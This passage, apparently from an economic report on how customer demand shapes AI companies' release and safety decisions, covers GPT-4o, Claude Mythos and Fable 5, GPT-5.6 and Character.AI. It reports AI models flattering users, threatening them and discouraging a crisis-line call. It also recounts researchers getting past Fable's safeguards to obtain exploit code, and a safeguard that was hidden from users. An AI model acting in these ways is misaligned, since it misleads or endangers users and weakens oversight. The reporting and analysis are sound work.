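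Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had reached $68 billion by the third quarter, so revenue on the scale of those costs is plausible. But the costs exclude electricity, staff and interest, and they cover only one year's purchases. Next year's purchases will add to them, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

For now, much of the money comes from borrowing and from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that AI developers' budgets come largely from investors who expect future revenue.

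Expected demand therefore drives much of the spending that actual demand would drive in the simple loop. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. Google had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September, and Anthropic had made commitments of a similar size. Nobody can yet know whether customers will want that much computing.

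Current sales still matter, because investors base their forecasts on them. Anthropic's share offering valued the company at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If revenue came in 10% higher and investors took this as a sign of faster growth, they might pay 24 times revenue instead, and the company's value would rise by 20%. It could then raise 20% more by selling the same stake. A disappointing quarter could have the opposite effect. Expectations can therefore make the loop both stronger and less stable than it would be if it depended on sales alone.

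Alphabet, Google's parent company, showed this instability in October. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and profit missed forecasts and its shares fell almost 13% in a day. Its large search business let it keep its spending plans, but a start-up that relied on selling shares might have had to cut its research.

Demand can slow research while computing is scarce, because a chip used to serve customers can't train a model at the same time. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". A developer that sells more this month may have to run fewer experiments, even if the sales later pay for more chips.

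### Whether ChatGPT sped up the field

AI researchers have argued for years about how much one commercial success can accelerate progress. The most detailed exchange concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people would rate highly. The technique helped make a usable assistant out of a program that continued whatever text it was given. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a step towards making advanced AI safe, but some people concerned about safety blamed that work for making AI more profitable.

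Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF did little for revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it once it mattered commercially. He also doubted that keeping AI less useful was a good way to slow it down, because people would underestimate what the models could do and spending would rise faster once they found out. In a later footnote, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

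Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

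Part of the disagreement was about what to count as AI investment. Habryka counted $200–500 billion a year in total, including spending inside large companies, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He then estimated that without the ChatGPT release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building human-level AI than most AI investment did, and that the race might have large effects of its own.

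Soon afterwards Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. One commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that two other models without RLHF did not. One badly trained chatbot can't settle whether RLHF was necessary, but Christiano's case that it added little rested mostly on comparisons of ordinary answers, and a company deciding whether to release a product cares a great deal about its worst ones.

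Later spending figures are hard to reconcile with a large immediate effect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $159 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and $154 billion in 2023. It then shows spending rising to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Companies may have moved money from other projects into AI in 2023, which the totals would not show, and data centres take time to plan. The later growth could reflect ChatGPT's success, the better models that followed, or both.

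Neither man measured anything, but their method is useful. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment a product brought forward, and by how long, because most of the money would have arrived eventually. Bringing $10 billion forward meant more in 2023 than it would now, because by the third quarter of 2026 the four largest spenders were spending that much every four or five days.

The same reasoning limits the credit that safety researchers can claim. Another commenter pointed out that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. He answered that doing useful research sooner matters. That is true, but it also matters if the research causes harm sooner.

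### Railways built before the traffic

Investors have often paid for capacity before customers needed it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that American railways in the Midwest were built ahead of settlement and created their own traffic. Albert Fishlow tested this idea in *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-Bellum Economy* (1965). If Schumpeter was right, the lines should have crossed thinly settled land and earned little until farmers came. Fishlow found that in the 1850s builders had mostly gone first to counties that already grew a lot of grain, and that many lines made reasonable profits early on. But some farmers had settled in those counties because they expected a railway, so the prospect of a line had helped to create the demand that existed before it was built.

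The later lines to the Pacific fit Schumpeter's account better, since there was little traffic for them to carry in the 1860s. The banker Jay Cooke promoted bonds for one of them, the Northern Pacific, with glowing descriptions of the climate along its route. Too few people bought the bonds, and his bank failed in 1873.

Between 1870 and 1890, the freight that American railways carried rose nearly sevenfold, but the average charge for moving a ton one mile fell by 58%, so freight receipts only about tripled. The Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe all went bankrupt in 1893. Investors lost money, but the trains kept running, and Chicago meatpackers and mail-order shops used cheap freight to reach customers across the country.

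### Fibre-optic cable

In the late 1990s Jack Grubman, a prominent telecoms analyst, told investors that "capacity actually creates demand in this business". Telephone and internet companies were laying fibre-optic cable across the United States on the widespread belief that internet traffic doubled every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, found that traffic was only doubling each year and that nobody had offered hard data for the faster rate.

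A second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for only a tenth of the long-distance capacity in use. The table projects each kind of traffic forward four years at the growth rates of the time.

| | Share of capacity in use, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size four years later, compared with the 1997 total |
|---|---|---|---|
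| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160% |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173% |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66% |
| Total | 100% | | 399% |

Demand grew about fourfold in four years, while potential capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid enough cable to multiply the length of fibre by five and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much. FEE, a free-market foundation, repeats a Wall Street Journal claim that only 2.6% of the capacity was in use.

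Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for traffic to double each year, which was about right. It still went bankrupt in 2002 because rivals who believed the higher growth figure built competing cables. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks and had also hidden billions of dollars in costs, collapsed that July. An AI developer could similarly forecast demand correctly and still lose money if its competitors overbuild.

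Companies are using the AI computing available in 2026, whereas most of the fibre in 2001 went unused. The rent for AI chips rose by nearly half over the past year. But some of the companies renting chips pay with investors' money, so full data centres are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they seem.

In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko offers the impression that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came along. This differs from the common claim that the unused fibre later made streaming video and cloud computing cheap. The lasting asset was the empty conduit. Builders had commonly buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later pulled new fibre through the others.

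AI chips have much shorter lives than the buildings and power connections that support them. Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital spending in the third quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. If customers' spending fell short and data centre owners went bankrupt, whoever bought their chips cheaply could train models for a few years at a fraction of today's cost. A crash would also reduce the money for new chips, but it might not slow progress in capabilities until the existing ones wore out or became obsolete.

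## Releases delayed, restricted and withdrawn

Demand matters for safety only if it changes what developers do with their models. The best test is a decision that went against customers' wishes, in which a developer or a government delayed a model, restricted who could use it or withdrew it. Five such decisions since the summer of 2025 have enough of a public record to examine.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested at once. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

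That warmth was also the main safety concern. In April 2025 an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The episode is unusually direct evidence that users' approval can outweigh testers' doubts when a company decides whether to release a model.

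Even without that update, GPT-4o was known for a style that The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls complacent and people-pleasing. Adam Raine had been talking to GPT-4o, and his parents sued OpenAI less than three weeks after the model's return.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to make room for the newer GPT-5, not because it considered GPT-4o dangerous, so bringing it back in August doesn't show that OpenAI gave up a safeguard it thought necessary. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, and subscribers who went back to GPT-4o lost that improvement. From September, OpenAI moved some emotionally sensitive conversations to another model even when the user had picked GPT-4o, and it continued to do so despite subscribers' complaints.

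On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the remaining demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had paid subscriptions, as in April 2025, and the 0.1% refers to all users, about 2% of subscribers used GPT-4o on a typical day.

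Users were angry again, TechRadar reported, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some trying to build their own replacements. This time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal, saying that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models now had the features people had missed. It didn't mention safety, though by then it was facing several lawsuits over GPT-4o. It left the model in its API for the time being, so businesses that had built on it could keep using it.

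The first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI says the feedback also directly shaped the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. We can't tell whether the second protest failed because fewer people took part, because the substitutes were better or because the lawsuits had made the model more expensive to keep. In August, though, a small group of devoted subscribers got OpenAI to reverse its decision in a day, while hundreds of millions of other users had no strong view.

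### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Anthropic believed the general-purpose model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair the flaws in their own software.

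Many others wanted access to Mythos. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reports that within two weeks several large American banks had access, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, but senior European sources knew of no European bank that did. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs were among those that asked for access to test their own systems. Retail Banker International reported that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all institutions should be able to use the model. But Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, told reporters that although everyone was trying to get access, it was right to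 limit it for now.

Much of this demand arose because the model was dangerous. A bank that expects criminals to have a similar model within a year wants to find its own weak points first, so it needs access more urgently the more alarming the model sounds. A developer can't treat such requests as ordinary commercial pressure, because refusing them may leave a hospital or a power company easier to attack. But every new organisation with access also adds staff who could misuse the model and computers from which somebody could steal login details.

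On 17 April, the American government was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, it was opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. A shortage of computing power would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to limit access even without the security concerns, but a company spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

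On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, twice as many as it had reportedly proposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because of the damage an attack on them would do, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many had probably asked to join, but by this account Anthropic didn't choose them for the size of their budgets.

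In the same post, Anthropic wrote that releasing such a model to everyone would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". A week later, on 9 June, it released such a model for general use, Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead.

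There is an innocent explanation for the suspicious-looking week between the two announcements. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the work may have been nearly finished by 2 June. Anthropic also launched safeguards that were strong but not precise, though the earlier post had called for both. They deliberately blocked many harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones.

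According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company believed that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and it didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably tell such a person from a student or a nurse. Anthropic released the model with nearly all biology questions blocked, rather than delay it for the weeks or months that a better classifier would have taken. Its stated aim was to reach as many users as possible as quickly as possible.

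Anthropic's wish to serve customers early seems to have affected both the release date and the safeguards, but it didn't simply weaken the safeguards. The company released the model sooner, with a broad classifier that made it worse for anyone with a biology question. If that classifier catches dangerous requests as well as a precise one would, releasing the model early doesn't make the public less safe.

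Another safeguard better fits the usual worry about haste. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with building frontier language models, and Anthropic didn't tell users when this was happening. The company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that hiding this one had let it "ship quickly" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected (Fortune, 2026). Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, warning that this might mean blocking more harmless requests.

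User complaints may also have led Anthropic to loosen its biology safeguards. On 7 August it introduced a new classifier that, in the company's tests, blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, so people would be sent to the weaker model less often. Anthropic had expected the original version to frustrate people and had always planned to refine it, so we can't attribute the change to complaints alone. The company says the new classifier still "generally" stops harmful requests and professional research that could be misused.

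Anthropic has kept the split between the two models. Access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When the company launched version 5.2 of both models in November, it let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic kept a model that customers badly wanted off general sale for nine weeks, until it had a similar model with safeguards. This is good evidence that a developer can resist strong demand, though Anthropic may have lost little by waiting. Its other models stayed on sale, which would have limited the lost revenue, and the restriction brought it a lot of publicity. No other company was selling a comparable model yet, though Anthropic expected others to have one within six to 12 months, so we can't tell how long it would have waited if a competitor had already been selling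 one.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the US government used export control laws to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

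The concern turned out to involve a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. If that is right, attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The government may still have worried that the same method would work on more dangerous requests.

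People using Fable 5 when the order took effect got an error message, and their new sessions ran on another model, such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic told businesses using its API to switch their software to other Claude models, according to 9to5Mac.

There are no public figures on how many customers went to a rival, but there is reason to think few did. Most had hardly begun to build on models that were three days old, and the models they had used the week before still worked. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the 19 days, but we don't know what it would have been with Fable on sale. The episode was closer to a delayed launch than to the loss of an established product. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would be a much harder test of whether they would stay.

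In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic used its customers as an argument against the recall. It objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass, and said that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also spent much of June lobbying officials in Washington, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attached conditions to the model's return. According to the article, it remains unclear how much competitive pressure affected his decision.

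Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious bypasses and computing power set aside for government research. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

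The government let a group of American organisations have Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it cleared Fable. Fable had far more users, so officials apparently cared more about who the users were than how many there were. Some of the Mythos users defend important computer systems, and their security needs may have counted for more than demand from millions of ordinary customers.

Demand didn't lead Anthropic to weaken the safeguards either. To make the model available again, Anthropic accepted a new classifier that interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, even though programmers are among its most valuable customers.

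People plainly still wanted Fable, since Anthropic rationed it. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to pay extra for it. But when Anthropic announced the return, it thanked users for their patience and credited researchers and industry partners with helping to bring the models back.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable was unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. At the start of June, the government had set up a voluntary process that let developers submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. OpenAI showed officials its plans. At the officials' request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners on 26 June and told the government who the partners were.

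In the announcement, OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and would keep testing during the preview. It also objected that such an arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that all three versions of the model went on general sale on 9 July.

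The preview lasted 13 days, but the government may have delayed the general release by less than that. OpenAI said on 26 June that it planned to make the models widely available "in the coming weeks", and it never published the release date it would have chosen on its own. It also could not easily refuse the government's request, because two weeks earlier the same officials had forced its main rival to withdraw a model.

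For the first five days of the preview, OpenAI couldn't lose customers to Fable, because Fable wasn't on sale either. Anthropic then resumed selling Fable, its best public model, and OpenAI waited eight more days to launch. If OpenAI could have launched on 1 July, those eight days are when the preview was most likely to lose it customers, though nobody has published an estimate.

Users had little say in this. Few of them could have tried GPT-5.6, so there was no group attached to it that would protest, as there had been with GPT-4o. OpenAI spoke for users instead, but it wasn't neutral, because it wanted to sell the model sooner. Later sales confirm that many people wanted the cheaper versions at the right price, but we can't tell from sales what anyone lost by waiting until July. We can confidently attribute only one change to the government, which is who got the model first.

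### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them based on celebrities or fiction. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on AI at Google, founded it in 2021, and by March 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. It was very popular with children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Soon afterwards, reporters found chatbots devoted to suicide on the service, one of which discouraged them from calling a crisis line (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

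More families sued, and Character.AI added warnings that directed users to mental health services. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

The restriction upset teenagers, as Jones describes in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. The company kept the restriction, but minors could still use a feature called Stories, as the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a January 2026 complaint. The complaint also accused the company of lacking parental controls and adequate filters.

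Character.AI turned away eager customers when it restricted chats for under-18 users, but safety may not have been its only motive. It acted a year after the first lawsuit, and regulators and politicians were also pressing it. The restrictions may also have lost it little business. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that the company had about 20 million monthly users, and that fewer than 10% of them said they were minors. The true share was probably higher, because some children lie about their age.

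The company's finances suggest that many of those users were worth very little to it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media reported from the chief executive's declaration to the bankruptcy court.

| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7 |
| Highest subscription revenue | 2.8 |
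| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8–9 |

In 2025, the company had 20 million users and spent about 50 cents per user per month on computing, while its monthly revenue never exceeded about 27 cents per user. Some of that computing was used to develop models, so serving one more user cost less than 50 cents a month. Even so, the company probably lost money on teenagers who chatted for hours and paid nothing, and removing them would have reduced its losses, at least until it could show them enough advertisements to cover the cost of serving them.

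Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Earlier in the year it had agreed to settle five of the lawsuits, including Garcia's, and Disney had offered $20 million for some of its intellectual property, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In court, the company blamed high costs and its legal and regulatory troubles. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) interprets the filings to mean that the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

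The limits on minors are unlikely to have caused the bankruptcy. If minors had brought in a third of the company's revenue at its peak, losing them would have cost about $1.8 million a month, roughly a fifth of its loss in August. The company's founders had also gone back to Google, and it was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, whose owners could afford to lose money on a chatbot for much longer.

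The company had a large audience but couldn't pay for its computing. Heavy use brought in little money, so the company had little financial reason to keep minors on the service, and the lawsuits gave it a considerable one to remove them. But it continued to serve minors for a year after the first suit. We don't know whether it hoped to profit from them later, believed its early changes were enough or was slow to act.

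Character.AI's audience still had some value in bankruptcy. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It said the service would keep running, but it wouldn't hand over the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Comparing the decisions

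The table gives a judgement on whether customer demand changed each decision. "No sign" means only that the public record contains no good evidence of an effect.

| | Whether people could have the model | When | Who | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, it came back | Yes, it stayed about six months longer | Yes, paying users only | No sign |
| Mythos and Fable | No sign | Probably, Fable came sooner | Partly, through requests to join | Yes, broad and partly hidden at first |
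| Withdrawal of 12 June | No sign | Unclear | No sign | No, they became stricter |
| GPT-5.6 | No sign | No sign | No, the government had a say | No sign |
| Character.AI | No sign | Possibly, by delaying the limits | No, minors lost open-ended chat | No, lawsuits and regulators mattered more |

Users had the clearest effect when they already had the model and the developer was free to give it back, and the least when a government had made the decision. Demand also seems to have influenced Anthropic's plans for Fable without any protest, since the company wanted to reach its customers quickly and designed its safeguards accordingly. This influence came to light only because Anthropic explained its reasons.

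Five decisions are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and they aren't a random sample. GPT-4o is on the list because its users were loud, the two cases from June because the government stepped in, and Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce a model it wasn't going to sell. A developer that drops a model after a bad test may never mention it, and companies don't normally announce that they cut a week of testing because customers were impatient. Demand is weaker than these cases suggest if many models were quietly shelved, but stronger if developers often cut testing short.

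Leaks occasionally reveal such decisions. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had withheld a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT, though it had been ready for about a year. Teachers wanted something like it, but OpenAI had surveyed loyal users and found that nearly a third would be put off by it, which was one reason the company hesitated. OpenAI also worried that the tool could harm people who weren't writing in their first language. The fear of losing customers apparently helped to hold back a safeguard while the model itself stayed on sale, so a list of delayed and withdrawn models would not include this case.

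## Demand compared with rivalry, governments and internal use

Customers were rarely the only source of pressure on the developer in the decisions above. Rivals were preparing launches, officials were making demands, and developers had their own uses for the models. To see how much demand adds, suppose that a better model attracted no more business than the one it replaced. Any remaining pressure to deploy would come from other sources.

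### A seller with and without rivals

In the earlier example, a week's delay cost Anthropic $284 million: $130 million in lost sales, $134 million from customers who left for good and $20 million in bills. The table changes that example in two ways. Lost sales and lost customers are a tenth as large if demand is weak, and disappointed customers have nowhere else to go if there are no close rivals.

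| Cost of a week's delay | Close rivals | No close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | $284 million | $150 million |
| Weak demand | $46 million | $33 million |

Rivals add $134 million to the cost of waiting when demand is strong, but only $13 million when it is weak. Customers leave for good only if they want a better model and can get one elsewhere. This part of the cost depends on both demand and rivalry, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

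A sole seller probably loses less by waiting than the table suggests, because much latent demand lasts. A tenant who can't get her lease translated this week will still want the translation next week and pay for it then. The seller permanently loses only the sales where the need expires, such as help with an essay due on Friday.

Rival companies gain little by launching first if nobody wants their product. They may still race if they expect customers to come later or want something other than sales, such as a scientific lead or a government's favour.

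### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Google was nearly a sole seller, and it waited. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but gave the public only limited demonstrations for more than 18 months. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company must move more conservatively than a small start-up, because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more.

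That caution did not last. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, the next day, and more than a million people joined the waiting list within 48 hours.

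Both launches went badly. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Microsoft's chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some users, and ten days after launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Google opened Bard to the public in March, labelling it an experiment. Bloomberg later reported that Google employees who tested Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar", and that the company had overruled a risk evaluation that found it wasn't ready.

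Google had had the capability since 2021, so capability alone doesn't explain its hurry to release Bard. ChatGPT both showed that the public wanted a chatbot and gave it one from a competitor. If ChatGPT had flopped, Google would have had little reason to rush. If Google had discovered the same demand in private tests, with no competitor, it could have spent several more months working on Bard's mistakes.

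Google had also held back earlier for a commercial reason, since a chatbot that answers questions directly might lead fewer people to click on search advertisements. Microsoft wanted some of that business and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. A year later, Bing's share of searches worldwide had risen by less than one point, so the loss Google had hurried to prevent mostly did not happen.

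### How quickly rivals take customers

A trained model doesn't wear out, so if it loses customers while its price stays the same, something better has probably arrived. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used this fact to measure rivalry. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026 from archived copies of OpenRouter's website, and matched the versions to capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability among those on sale when it launched.

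The median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. It had lost three-quarters after 20 weeks, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left. The leading versions in the sample faced a comparable release from another developer more than once every two weeks.

To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed as a baseline. They assumed that these versions were no less attractive in themselves than the week before, so any fall in their combined share measured how much more attractive the alternatives had become. They then divided that improvement among the products that gained from it. For 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, rivals' newer versions accounted for 84% of the loss and the developer's own newer versions for 14%.

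Those percentages depend on the method. With other minimum ages between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for between 76% and 90% of the loss, but with a minimum of 52 weeks they account for only 53%, based on a smaller and less typical set of old models. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer when they upgrade, its newer versions explain about a third of the loss, though rivals' versions still explain more. A steep fall can also follow a developer's own release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor, though rivals released comparable versions in the same weeks.

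A model's share can fall without its income falling much. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that survived the year was earning only 8% less by the end. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found a similar pattern for whole companies. The top four American developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 64% to 23%, while the number of tokens they supplied grew nearly fortyfold. A developer in this position loses growth more than existing sales, which is still serious if it has signed computing contracts expecting to grow.

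Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the loss:

yearly decline in share (in logarithms) = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, *s* is the share the version or company already has, and *g* is how much rivals' capability grows in a year. They estimate θ at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price gets about 15 times the share. With *g* at 1.03 standard deviations a year, the formula gives the losses below.

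| | Share lost in a year | Share lost in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One version, while everyone else keeps improving | 94% | 5% |
| A leading developer that stops releasing, while others continue | 87% | 4% |
| A leading developer, if every closed-model developer stops releasing | 41% | 1% |

In the table's last row, customers gradually leave for open-weight models. A joint pause would therefore remove about three-quarters of a developer's weekly loss from pausing alone. The loss from a brief pause would at first be smaller than the table implies, because customers take weeks to switch. The researchers estimate that half of the eventual switching happens in about five and a half weeks.

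A rival's better model takes customers only because customers want better models, so competition for sales is one way that demand puts pressure on a developer. If customers didn't care about capability, θ and every number in the table would be zero, and this kind of rivalry would disappear.

The pressure to deploy also varies with what people use the models for. In programming, a frontier version loses half its share of tokens in nine weeks. In role-play it takes 29 weeks, and in translation the share does not measurably decline, probably because older models already translate well enough for most customers. A developer that sells mainly to programmers, as Anthropic does, therefore has much more reason to hurry than one that sells mainly to translators.

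OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues expect large firms with tested, integrated systems to switch more slowly. In their own consumer apps, developers usually move everybody to a new model on the day of release. The twelve-week figure is best read as the speed at which rivals can win business that is open to competition, which excludes much of the industry's revenue.

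The same study estimates whether business stealing leads to too much investment in AI. When a developer improves its model, some of its gain is profit taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit society, but customers also get value that they don't pay for. Zhang and colleagues' main estimate is that the profit taken from rivals is 74% as large as the value customers don't pay for, so developers invest too little, and a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer. This estimate includes only the effects on developers and their customers. If an improvement were expected to cause other people harm worth more than 17% of the developer's own gain, the conclusion would reverse.

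### Models of a race

Researchers were studying AI races before there were any customers to compete for. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut safety in order to be first. Their model has four parts:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
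2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
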